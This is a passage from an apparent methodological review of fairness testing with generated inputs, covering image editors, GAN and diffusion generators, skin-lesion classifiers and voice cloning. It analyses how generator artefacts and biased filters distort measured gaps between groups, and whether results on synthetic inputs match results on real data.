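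For the realism check, they trained a separate network for each combination of original and target race, using 2,500 real X-rays of patients of the target race and 2,500 generated ones. The figures below are AUC values, which give the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

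| Original race | Generated as White | Generated as Black | Generated as Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Black | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

When the race stayed the same, the networks scored 0.51 or 0.52, close to chance. When the race changed, the case that matters for a fairness test, they scored between 0.54 and 0.58, with an average of 0.56. Each network was tested on only about 500 images, so chance could shift any single score by about 0.03. But all six scores for changed race are higher than all three for unchanged race, so the difference is probably real.

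Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to remaining traces of the original race rather than to artefacts. This is plausible. Another possible explanation is that the real patients of the target race differ from the original patients in age, build or the equipment used to X-ray them. An edit that correctly left those factors unchanged would then be easier to tell apart from the real X-rays. A score of exactly 0.5 is therefore not the ideal, because an editor might reach it only by changing more than race, much as CycleGAN can add smiles when it turns men into women.

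The check also used only healthy patients, to keep disease from affecting the comparison. It therefore can't show whether the generator preserves signs of disease, which the diagnostic networks are meant to detect. Ma and colleagues warn that the generator could add something that resembles disease, in which case a fair network might appear biased in their test. They recommend that radiologists inspect the edited images.

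A picture can look real and still show the wrong attribute, contain an extra change or have a different correct answer. A score near chance may mean only that the network was too weak, or had too few examples, to find the traces.

### Placebo edits

The validity of a generated input depends mostly on whether the system under test reacts to the traces of editing. A tester can check this with a placebo edit, which processes the input in the same way without changing the protected attribute.

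Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested aesthetic scorers, models that rate pictures and help to select training data for image generators. Xu made the skin in 210 real photographs lighter or darker by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale. Two of the scorers, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, gave lower ratings when the skin changed in either direction. Xu then applied the same shift to everything except the skin, and the ratings fell by a similar amount. The ratio between the two penalties was 0.81 for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 for PickScore, and neither differed reliably from 1. The scorers were mostly reacting to the alteration itself, so a tester who had only darkened the skin would have reported a bias against dark skin.

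Xu also measured the damage done by each edit and included it in a regression,

score = α + β · attribute + γ · artefact,

where α is a baseline for each photograph. For skin, the artefact term is the share of skin pixels pushed beyond the range of displayable colours. The regression separates the two effects only if the attribute can change without a matching change in the artefact. Xu concludes that this is possible for skin tone but not for body shape, because the program has to warp the picture to widen or narrow a torso.

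For speech, a tester could raise a voice by several semitones and lower it again, which leaves only the effects of the processing.

### How many reported violations are false

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pairs, of which 30% are invalid. The output changes on 5% of the valid pairs and on 20% of the invalid ones. The tester then records

700 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.20 = 35 + 60 = 95 violations.

Of these, 60 are false alarms, or 63%. The reported violation rate is 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate of 5%. In general, if a share i of the pairs is invalid, and the output changes on a share v of valid pairs and a share w of invalid ones, the spurious share of reported violations is

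i · w / (i · w + (1 − i) · v).

Nearly half of the edited power-line pictures were invalid, so an invalid share of 30% is not pessimistic. The share of reported violations that are spurious also grows as systems improve. If the output changed on only 1% of valid pairs, 7 of the 67 reported violations would be real and the other 90% would be spurious.

The next table shows what filtering does, assuming that the filter's mistakes have nothing to do with whether the output changed:

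| Filter | Pairs left | Violations left | Reported rate | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% | 63% |
| Removes half of the invalid pairs | 850 | 65 | 7.6% | 46% |
| Judges 96% of valid and 96% of invalid pairs correctly | 684 | 36 | 5.3% | 7% |
| Perfect | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 0% |

Even a mediocre filter helps, but nearly half of the remaining violations are false. The assumption behind the table may also be wrong, for instance if the filter rejects more valid pairs from some groups than from others.

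The tester should inspect all 95 reported violations and a random sample of the 905 pairs with unchanged outputs. Inspecting the reported violations shows that 35 are real. Dividing 35 by all 1,000 pairs gives a rate of 3.5%, which is too low because the total includes 60 invalid reported violations and 240 invalid unchanged pairs. If about 27% of the sample is invalid, roughly 665 of the unchanged pairs are valid, and the rate is 35 / (35 + 665), or 5%.

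Ghobari and colleagues reduce the labour of filtering with a program called HiL-TV:

1. People label some of the edited images as valid or invalid.
2. The program compares every edited image with its original using 13 measures, such as differences in pixels, texture and the features a neural network detects.
3. It trains a classifier to predict validity from these measures.
4. It accepts the predictions about which the classifier is confident, and asks people to label a batch of the remaining images.
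5. It retrains the classifier and repeats the last step until every image has a label.

For the power-line photographs, the program reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. With the same amount of human labelling, it did better than methods that rely on a single measure. Savings were smaller on a public set of tiny photographs, where people had to label 48.8% of the images to reach 96% and 82.1% to reach 99%. The figures may differ for face or voice edits and would need to be tested there, since a small change to a mouth or a vowel may matter a great deal but barely change the 13 measures.

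### Unusual but possible inputs

The case for discarding unrealistic inputs is that a system's behaviour on something it will never receive harms nobody. Ghobari and colleagues add that such inputs take time away from finding real faults. But a filter can't easily distinguish an impossible input from a rare one, such as the images of men with feminine hairstyles that Liang and colleagues' raters found uncanny. A person who speaks with an electrolarynx, a device that replaces the vocal folds after throat surgery, has a buzzing, monotonous voice that a realism filter could reject as bad synthesis. Some people who can't speak use a speech synthesiser every day, so even obviously synthetic speech is a realistic input for a voice assistant.

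Generators have a similar filter built in. Truncation, a common setting in GANs, moves each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where ψ is between 0 and 1 and lower values give more typical images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried several values while searching for handwritten digits that a classifier gets wrong. Without truncation, people accepted 11 of 25 images, or 44%. With ψ at 0.6 they accepted 20 of 25, or 80%, but the average LPIPS distance between accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152, so the images were more alike.

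Truncation makes generated faces look better, but it could remove nearly all faces with a rare trait from the test. Suppose a trait follows a normal distribution across the codes and counts as rare when it is more than two standard deviations above average. Without truncation, about one face in 44 has it. With ψ at 0.6, a code must start out more than 3.3 standard deviations above average to produce the trait, so only about one face in 2,300 has it.

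Realism should therefore mean that the system could receive the input, even if only rarely. Riccio and Tonella count an input as valid if people can confidently recognise what it shows. This is a reasonable minimum, because the system's answer to such an input can be right or wrong. Testers can keep the strange-looking inputs that meet this minimum, report them separately from the ordinary ones, and look for real photographs or recordings with the same unusual features.

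Even an impossible input can help diagnose a system's faults. If a smile detector changes its output when a beard is added to a cartoonish face, but not after a placebo edit of the same size, the detector is sensitive to beards at least under those conditions. The tester can then check for the same sensitivity in real photographs. The tester can't count the result towards a violation rate, because no one knows how often real users would encounter the same failure.

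## When the generator is itself biased

Defective test inputs distort a comparison between groups most when the generator produces more of them for one group than another. A tester may then find a gap in a system that treats both groups alike, or miss a real one.

### A model of the measured gap

Let E_a be the system's error rate for group a on faithful inputs, and D_a the amount by which the generator's defects raise or lower that rate. The tester measures E_a + D_a, so for two groups

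measured gap = (E_a − E_b) + (D_a − D_b).

The first bracket is the gap due to the system, and the second is the gap due to artefacts that differ by group. A positive gap means more errors for group a. If the artefacts affect both groups equally, the second bracket is zero and the measured gap is correct, even though both error rates are wrong.

Suppose a generator distorts the mouth in 20% of its pictures of group A and in 5% of its pictures of group B. Each distortion raises a smile detector's chance of error by 40 percentage points, which adds 8 points to the error rate for A and 2 points to the rate for B. Two detectors tested with these pictures give the following results:

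| Detector | True error, A | True error, B | Measured error, A | Measured error, B | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 5% | 5% | 13% | 7% | 0 | 6 points |
| Worse for B | 6% | 12% | 14% | 14% | −6 points | 0 |

The tester would report the fair detector as biased and the biased one as fair.

Defects can also make the task easier. If a generator gives nearly every woman long hair and makeup, a gender classifier will make fewer errors on the generated women than on real ones, so D is negative for women. The size of D depends on the system as well as the generator. A distorted mouth may cause errors in a smile detector but not in an age estimator.

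### Skewed training data and uneven quality

StyleGAN2's training photographs overrepresent white people, and Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the generator tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces. They partly corrected this by using human ratings to find the latent codes that produced other faces. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) found that GANs trained on sets with 20%, 50% and 80% Black faces generated faces with much the same racial mix as their training photographs. Truncation, which makes faces more typical, also made the mix more unequal.

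Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, describe this imbalance mathematically. Suppose a group makes up a share α of the population and β of the training images. Even with a very large training set, the distribution the generator learns will very probably differ from the true one by more than

|α − β| / 2 · H²,

where H² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different the two groups' images are. The difference between the distributions is the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. With α at 50%, β at 80% and H² at 0.6, it is more than 0.09, and adding photographs with the same imbalance doesn't help.

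This limit concerns only the mix of groups, which a tester can correct by generating equal numbers of each, but differences in quality are harder to fix. Rosenberg and colleagues examined faces from a GAN trained on CelebA, where over 58% of the training photographs show women. The most faithful faces were mostly of women and the least faithful mostly of men, as expected if quality depends on the number of examples. But in the 2022 study of GANs and race, raters preferred the white faces to the Black ones regardless of the training mix, so the number of examples can't fully explain differences in quality. The raters' own preferences may also have affected the results.

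Rosenberg and colleagues also surveyed people about pictures from two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision. Participants saw each face before and after an edit, such as adding a smile or sunglasses. The table shows the percentage of edits they judged correct:

| Pictures | East Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, names of non-celebrities | 87.5 | 84.6 | 90.3 | 83.8 |
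| Realistic Vision, celebrities | 78.4 | 69.5 | 80.7 | 51.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities | 79.9 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 69.9 |

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that majority groups got better pictures. Before editing, White faces had the highest quality rating in the first set (4.52 out of 5) and the lowest in the third (4.04). Edits worked least well on White people in two of the three sets. A tester therefore can't assume that a minority group has the worst pictures, and has to check each generator.

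### Biased filters and labels

Testers often use a second model to label generated inputs or discard bad ones, and its errors can also affect the results. Suppose a filter keeps a picture only if a gender classifier's label matches the prompt. If the classifier labels short-haired women as men, the filter discards pictures of them. A system that makes the same mistake is then never tested on those pictures, so its measured error rate for women is too low.

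*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) evaluated seven tools that measure gender bias in the output of image generators. None was accurate, and some overestimated the bias by up to 26.95%. Low-quality images were one cause. An improved tool that filtered out 82.91% of those images came within 0.47% to 1.23% of the correct figure.

People often use reward models, which score a picture's quality or its fit to a prompt, to choose which generated pictures to keep. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of image generators to raise these scores. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people became ones that a classifier labelled as White. Adjusting the noise changes a picture far more than filtering does, but a filter based on the same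 scores might well favour pictures that the classifier would label as White.

The researchers also scored matched sets of generated pictures, including SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS. ImageReward and HPS generally ranked pictures of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked those of Black people last. This experiment is itself a fairness test with generated inputs, so the gap model applies to it too. If the generators produced worse pictures of Black people, even an unbiased quality scorer would rank those pictures lower.

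### The audit of portrait editors

An image-editing model can change a person's race or skin tone when the instruction has nothing to do with either. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing*, tested three editors with freely available weights: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They began with 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, such as showing the person as a senior executive or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender. The main experiment produced 5,040 pictures. Another 500 repeated edits and a separate test of 100 pictures brought the total to 5,640.

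Two vision-language models compared each result with its original. Between 62% and 71% of the edited pictures had lighter skin. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The next table shows the percentage of pictures in which the person's apparent race had changed or become ambiguous:

| Editor | White | East Asian | Southeast Asian | Latino | Black | Middle Eastern | Indian |
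|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1.3 | 9.6 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 18.5 |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.0 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.7 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 8.8 |

The editors almost never changed the race of White people, which is strong evidence of a difference between races. The exact rates are less certain because each race is represented by only 12 portraits, and the prompt for the judging models named the original person's race, which may have made them more likely to report changes. People who rated a sample of 500 edits also found that lightening varied by race, but they reported less of it than the models did.

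Skin lightening can distort even a test that has nothing to do with race. If an editor turns a photo of an Indian man into one of an Indian woman and lightens the skin, the two photos differ in skin tone as well as gender. A system that does worse on dark skin would then appear to be biased against men.

In the separate test for gender stereotypes about occupations, Seo and colleagues gave FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit a man's and a woman's portrait, each with a sentence about someone's job. The result showed the gender that people associate with the job in 84% of cases for FLUX.2-dev and 86% for Qwen-Image-Edit. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the occupation, but 40 of the 50 sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype. One is "The CEO liked the hairdresser because he liked the hairstyles provided." An editor with no stereotypes that followed the pronouns and chose at random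 for the other ten sentences would score 90%. In the main experiment, which used no such pronouns, average scores for gender change were between 1.20 and 1.41 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change).

Adding a description of the person's features to the instruction, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones", made FLUX.2-dev preserve race better. The race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and by 0.06 for White people. These reductions look too large, because they average 0.87 points across the seven races, while the main experiment's average score of 1.62 could fall by at most 0.62 before reaching the minimum of 1. The smaller sample in this comparison may explain part of the discrepancy. The descriptions also lowered the score for carrying out the requested edit by 0.43 points, and a weaker edit can hide a violation in a fairness test.

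### Quality metrics that differ by group

A tester who wants to know whether a generator draws all groups equally well may turn to an automatic quality metric, but the metric can be biased as well. *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias* (2026) examines metrics that use an encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, to measure how far generated pictures are from real ones. The study's measure of disparity is

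|d_A − d_B| / d,

where d_A and d_B are the distances for two groups and d is the distance for all pictures together. Distances of 12 for women, 8 for men and 10 overall give a disparity of 0.4. If the pictures of both groups are equally good, a reliable encoder should give a value close to zero.

The researchers used a diffusion model to generate pictures of people of four races in ten professions. To get pictures of equally poor quality, they made the model's settings worse in the same way for everyone, for example by cutting the number of denoising steps from 40 to 20. The CLIP encoder placed most good pictures near others of the same gender, but often placed poor ones among pictures of the wrong gender. Such an encoder would give wrong results for both the quality of a poor picture and the gender of the person in it.

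Asking a vision-language model about image quality was no more dependable. PaliGemma treated men and women similarly when asked whether a picture was real or fake, but not when asked whether the person's limbs were distorted. BLIP showed the reverse pattern. Both models showed larger differences between races than between genders.

The study's weak point is its evidence that the pictures were equally poor. The researchers checked this with four other automatic quality models, which could share the bias being tested for. Their scores showed no significant difference between men and women in how much quality fell, but the published check does not cover race. Some of the apparent racial bias in the metrics could therefore be a real difference in picture quality.

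Quality models trained on faces were more biased in this study than those trained on general photographs. Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, had found the same for real photographs, where face-specific methods favoured white people. By contrast, *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) found no substantial differences between demographic groups for most of the measures it examined in four collections of faces. The exceptions were average luminance and dynamic range (the spread between dark and bright), which varied with skin tone. A filter that rejects pictures below a fixed brightness would therefore discard more pictures of dark-skinned people.

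Metrics can also be unreliable for every group. Rosenberg and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.35 between CLIP's score for whether an edit had worked and the judgments of the people they surveyed.

### Cloned voices of gender-expansive speakers

Speech generators also reproduce some groups' voices better than others. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026), in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, tested six voice-cloning models on gender-expansive speakers, meaning people who do not identify as cisgender. They cloned the voices of 14 such speakers and 14 others from about ten seconds of speech each, and had every clone read 15 sentences. Sixteen listeners rated, from 0 to 100, how similar the clones of eight speakers (four from each group) sounded to the originals. The researchers also transcribed all the cloned speech with the recogniser Whisper.

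| Cloning model | Similarity, gender-expansive | Similarity, others | Word error rate, gender-expansive | Word error rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| E2TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | 14.1% | 7.2% |

Listeners rated XTTS and LinaSpeech as reproducing gender-expansive voices worse than other voices, and F5TTS, E2TTS and CosyVoice2 as reproducing them better. The difference for Zonos was not significant. Francis and colleagues suggest that the training data may be responsible, since XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, and F5TTS and E2TTS on spontaneous speech, which is more varied.

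The choice of generator can greatly affect the result of a fairness test. The recogniser, speakers and sentences were the same, yet the gap in word error rate between the groups was 6.9 percentage points with LinaSpeech, 0.1 with CosyVoice2 and −0.8 with Zonos. Only the LinaSpeech gap was clearly significant. A tester who used only LinaSpeech might conclude that Whisper works badly for gender-expansive people.

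Automatic metrics would not have clearly revealed the bias. Three speaker-recognition networks scored how similar the clones were to the originals. For Zonos, the gender-expansive clones scored higher on one network, lower on another, and no differently on the third. For XTTS, none of the networks detected the 12-point difference that listeners heard, and the gender-expansive clones scored slightly higher on one network.

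Two programs that predict how listeners would rate speech quality also gave conflicting results. One gave gender-expansive clones lower scores for all six models. The other gave them higher scores for CosyVoice2 and LinaSpeech, and its scores for the other four models did not differ significantly. Both programs predict general quality rather than similarity to a speaker, so their results do not necessarily contradict the listeners' judgments.

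The significance tests treat the 192 ratings per group for each model as independent, but those ratings cover only four speakers, and a different four could give different results. The two groups' recordings also came from separate collections, and differences in recording quality may have affected the clones.

### Reducing the artefact gap

Testers have four main ways to deal with the second bracket of the gap model:

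| Remedy | What it removes from the artefact gap | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate inputs without changing the attribute | Defects caused by the processing itself | Defects that appear only when the attribute changes |
| Use several generators | Defects peculiar to one generator, in part | Biases that the generators share |
| Have people label the inputs | Wrong labels and visible leakage | Traces that people can't see, and the raters' own biases |
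| Report quality by group | Nothing by itself | The whole gap, unless the tester also compares inputs of equal quality |

As a control, the tester can have the generator reproduce real inputs and compare the error rates on the originals and the copies. ImageCFGen's reconstructions are an example of such copies. For speech, the tester can clone a speaker's voice and have the clone read the speaker's original words. In the smile-detector example, redrawing real photographs of both groups would raise the error rate by 8 points for A and 2 for B, an artefact gap of 6 points. Subtracting 6 from the measured gaps of 6 and 0 gives the true gaps of 0 and −6. The photographs of A don't have to match those of B, because the tester compares each photograph only with its own copy.

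This control is harder to apply to editors that follow instructions. An editor instructed to change nothing may return the photograph untouched, without the usual editing defects. A placebo edit of similar size works better, such as a change of clothes when the system should ignore clothing. The tester also has to check that the control preserves race and gender, since the editors in Seo and colleagues' audit often changed race without being instructed to.

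Testing with several generators shows whether a result depends on one of them. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues, 2025) tested five synthetic-face detectors on images from StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, with 25 controlled attributes. Two of the detectors, UIA-ViT and CapsuleNet, showed significant bias on more than half of the attributes with StyleGAN images but on none with Stable Diffusion images. For the attribute "man", three of the five detectors showed bias with StyleGAN images and only one with Stable Diffusion images.

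Lamsaf and colleagues nevertheless argue that the biases do not come from the generators, because the five programs showed different patterns on the same pictures. That doesn't follow, since the same generator defect can affect different programs in different ways. These programs detect the traces that generators leave, so their results should depend somewhat on the generator. A smile detector should be less sensitive to the choice of generator. If two generators still give different gaps, the tester should report both, since their average is correct only if their artefact gaps cancel out. Agreement between two generators is limited evidence when both learned from similar web photographs.

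Human labels correct cases where the generator produced the wrong group or changed an input's correct answer. Quality ratings, preferably also from people, show readers how large the artefact gap might be. A tester can also compare only inputs with similar ratings, though two pictures that look equally good to a person may still affect the system differently.

### Binary gender and coarse race categories

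The model compares the averages of two groups, so its result depends on how the tester defines the groups. Across the three editors, race changed in an average of about 14% of the edits of Indian people, 12% for Southeast Asian people and 6% for East Asian people. A single "Asian" category would give a figure of about 10% and hide the difference. The 2022 study of GANs and race used only the labels Black and white because raters found these easiest to tell apart. This made the labels more consistent, but the results don't extend to other groups.

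Binary gender labels cause a similar problem. An image editor used to turn a woman into a man is not meant to produce androgynous faces, and a filter that keeps only clear-cut cases removes any that appear by chance. A classifier that can only output "woman" or "man" has no correct output for a non-binary person, so an error rate based on binary labels can't count this failure.

Labels can also misrepresent the people in a comparison group. Francis and colleagues took their other speakers from GLOBE, a speech collection, and assumed that most of them were cisgender. GLOBE's creators had used a classifier to assign a gender to speakers who had not stated one. The label "gender-expansive" is also broad, so an average over trans men, trans women and non-binary people can hide differences between them.

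Testers can avoid some of these problems by asking raters to score perceived gender or skin tone on a scale, and by keeping those scores separate from what people report about themselves. But the generator has probably learned from fewer examples of narrower groups, so finer categories may widen the artefact gap. Francis and colleagues found only two speech collections that explicitly included queer speakers, and only one was suitable for their study. They warn that a larger public collection could expose its speakers to abuse, and recommend controlled access and involving queer communities throughout.

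## Whether results on generated inputs match results on real ones

Even after checking the generated inputs, a tester may want to know whether a system gives the same results on real photographs or recordings. Researchers who make this comparison often report "similar" or "consistent" patterns, which can mean several things:

- **Same verdict:** the system passes both tests or fails both.
- **Same ranking:** the tests put several systems in the same order of fairness.
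- **Same worst-served group:** the same people fare worst in both tests.
- **Same size of gap:** the difference between groups is about equally large.

Suppose a tester measures the error rates of two smile detectors, X and Y, for three groups. A detector fails if its error rates for the best- and worst-served groups differ by more than 5 percentage points. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

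| Detector and inputs | Group A | Group B | Group C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, real | 5 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| X, generated | 10 | 30 | 14 | 20 |
| Y, real | 6 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Y, generated | 12 | 24 | 15 | 12 |

Both detectors fail the fairness test on both real and generated pictures, and Y has the smaller gap on both. But each gap is twice as large on the generated pictures, and the worst-served group is B instead of C. The generated pictures would therefore lead someone to choose the right detector, but they would also lead an engineer to collect more photographs of group B when group C needs them more.

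Gap sizes can also be nearly the same on real and generated photographs while the verdicts and ranking differ. If the gaps were 5.4 for X and 4.6 for Y on real photographs, and 4.7 for X and 5.3 for Y on generated ones, both verdicts would change and the ranking would reverse, even though the worst-served group could stay the same.

### Generated and real melanomas

In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Frolov and colleagues (2025) tested three published classifiers for melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained a diffusion model on roughly 500,000 captioned images from ISIC, a public archive of skin lesions. The model then generated 850 melanoma images for each combination of two sexes, eight ages and six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from I (palest) to VI (darkest). This produced 81,600 images. The real images came from a collection called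 MILK10K.

The measure is sensitivity, the share of melanomas that a classifier detects. The gaps below are differences in sensitivity between the best- and worst-served groups, in percentage points:

| Classifier | Attribute | Gap, generated | Gap, real | Worst served, generated | Worst served, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | Sex | 1.1 | 6.2 | Women | Women |
| DeepGuide | Age | 11.5 | 9.8 | 30 | 20 |
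| DeepGuide | Skin type | 3.3 | 17.3 | IV | I |
| MelaNet | Sex | 1.2 | 8.8 | Women | Women |
| MelaNet | Age | 42.9 | 62.8 | 20 | 30 |
| MelaNet | Skin type | 13.2 | 34.0 | IV | V |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Sex | 9.9 | 15.7 | Men | Men |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Age | 6.8 | 22.2 | 30 | 70 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Skin type | 13.1 | 14.8 | IV | I |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the generated and real images show similar patterns. For each of the three classifiers, the worst-served sex is the same on both sets of images, though that would happen by chance one time in eight. The worst-served age group and skin type never match. SkinLesionDensenet's sensitivity for 30-year-olds was its lowest for any age group on the generated images (44.0%) but its highest on the real ones (57.1%).

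The size of the gaps doesn't match either. Eight of the nine are larger on real images, and with a limit of 5 points, three results would change from a pass to a fail. Rankings agree better. The classifier with the largest gap is the same on both sets for every attribute, but the one with the smallest gap is the same only for sex. (The paper names MelaNet as the fairest classifier for sex and skin type, which its own figures contradict.)

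The paper gives no statistic for how closely the results agree. Besides the results for sex, its conclusion is based on charts in which MelaNet's sensitivity rises with age on both sets and the three classifiers keep the same order of overall sensitivity. For MelaNet, the researchers also plotted sensitivity as they added images, and the curves for generated and real images settled at similar levels for sex and skin type but not for age. Even where sensitivity is similar, fairness may differ, because a classifier can detect about the same share of melanomas in both sets but miss them in different groups of people.

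The mismatches have several possible causes. The generated images did not become steadily darker from type I to type VI, so the test may not have varied skin tone much. Watanabe and colleagues observed the same in real images and attribute it to lighting and camera settings. DeepGuide also detected only about 5% of the generated melanomas, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. The researchers advise checking that a classifier has reasonable sensitivity before comparing groups, and DeepGuide would fail that check.

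The test on real images is also weak for some skin types. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but the three classifiers' sensitivities for skin type I on real images are 12.5%, 68.75% and 31.25%. These are all exact multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the group contains only 16 melanomas or a small multiple of that. With 16 images, a sensitivity of 31% has a margin of error of about 23 points in either direction. The results on real images therefore can't establish which skin type the classifiers serve worst.

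### A second generator and a set of photographs

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models with more than 30 million pairs of generated pictures. Each pair shows two people side by side, often doing one of 75 activities, and the model answers questions such as whom to hire as a cook. The main measure is selection frequency, the percentage of times a model chooses people of a given identity when they are an option. The identities cover eight dimensions, including race, religion, disability and age.

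The main pictures came from the image generator FLUX. To check whether the results depended on it, Raj and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make 100 pairs of people cooking and tested five models on them. They describe the results as broadly consistent with those from FLUX. With both generators, for example, the models chose Chinese, Russian and obese people less often than others. This is weak evidence of agreement, because 100 pairs contain only 200 people. Even with just 50 identities, each would appear four times on average, and an identity that appears four times can only be chosen 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.

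Raj and colleagues compared results on generated images with results on real photographs from the PATA collection, using pictures of people cooking or programming. The pictures showed men and women from five groups: Black, Caucasian, East Asian, Hispanic and Indian. The researchers asked the same five models the same questions about matching sets of real and generated pairs. They report that the results matched closely for most groups, with a few outliers, such as LLaVA 1.6 on cooking and GPT-5.2 on programming. With both real and generated images, LLaVA 1.6 strongly preferred Hispanic people and Llama 3.2 rarely chose Black people.

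The average signed difference in selection frequency, one of their measures of agreement, provides very little information. If a model picks exactly one person from each pair and all groups appear equally often, the average selection frequency is 50% whatever the pictures show. Increases for some groups then cancel decreases for others, and the average difference is zero even if every preference has reversed. The average absolute difference, which they also calculate, doesn't have this problem.

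The photographs cover two of the 75 activities and none of the religions, disabilities or ages, so they don't show whether results match for most of the benchmark. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely separate the generator's biases from those of the models.

### Voices cloned from real speakers

For speech, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, had a text-to-speech program read 400 multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean. They varied the accent, the speaker's gender and the order of the answer options, and tested nine models that accept audio. They then repeated part of the English test with voices cloned from three real people, one with an American accent, one with a British accent and one with an Indian accent.

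Their measure of sensitivity starts from the entropy of a model's answers to one question in one accent,

H = −Σ p log₄ p,

where p is the share of answers that went to each of the four options. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.5 if it divides its answers equally between two options. The entropy shift is the average difference in H between pairs of accents, so a model with H = 0 for the American voice and 0.5 for the Indian one has a shift of 0.5. The measure has a blind spot. A model that always answers A to the American voice and always B to the Indian one has H = 0 for both and a shift of 0, even though the accent changed every answer.

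The table gives the average shifts for the five models in the comparison:

| Model | Option order, text-to-speech | Option order, cloned | Accent, text-to-speech | Accent, cloned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.179 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.155 | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Phi 4 | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
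| Gemma 3n E2B | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.125 | 0.027 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the main trends and the ranking of the models were the same for generated and real voices. The order of the options did matter more than the accent for every model with both kinds of voice, but the ranking by sensitivity to accent changed. Gemma 3n E2B was the most sensitive model with one kind of voice and the least sensitive with the other. The rank correlation between the two kinds of voice is −0.1 for accent and 0.7 for option order, so the rankings agree better on the factor that is less relevant to fairness.

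Cloned voices are synthetic speech, so this compares two generators rather than generated inputs with real ones. The comparison also used only one speaker per accent and did not include gender.

### A correlation above 0.9 for emotion

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, from August 2026, compares synthetic speech with human recordings. It tests whether audio models can identify which of two replies suits a speaker's tone of voice. The words stay the same while the emotion changes, for example from anger to sadness, so the test involves no protected attribute. The synthetic version has 189 sentences, each spoken in two emotions.

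Each model faced three tasks for every item:

- **Perception:** name the emotion in the recording.
- **Mapping:** choose the better reply from a transcript that states the emotion.
- **Judgment:** choose the better reply from the recording alone.

A model can be right or wrong on each of the three tasks, so each item has eight possible outcomes. The researchers calculated the share of items with each outcome, first using synthetic speech and then using actors' recordings of the speaker. The rank correlation between the two sets of shares was above 0.9 for every model.

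Part of this agreement is to be expected, because the mapping task uses only text and so doesn't depend on the voice. If a model gets that task right on 90% of items, the four outcomes that include a correct mapping account for 90% of the items in both versions, and the other four account for 10%. If each of the first four is more common than any of the others, the rank correlation would average 0.76 even if the order within each set of four were random. A correlation above 0.9 is still higher than that, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

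The models also made little use of the voice. Without a hint to pay attention to tone, each of the 11 got between 48% and 55% of the synthetic judgments right, where guessing would give 50%. A model that does not use tone will give similar results on synthetic and human speech, even if the two sound different.

Even a perfect match between results on generated and real speech for emotion would not show that results also match for accent. The researchers could instruct the synthesiser to sound angry, and they replaced the actors' recordings in the main test because the emotions in them were often unclear. Accents may have the opposite problem, since cloning can weaken an accent that is obvious in the original recording.

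### How well real recordings agree with each other

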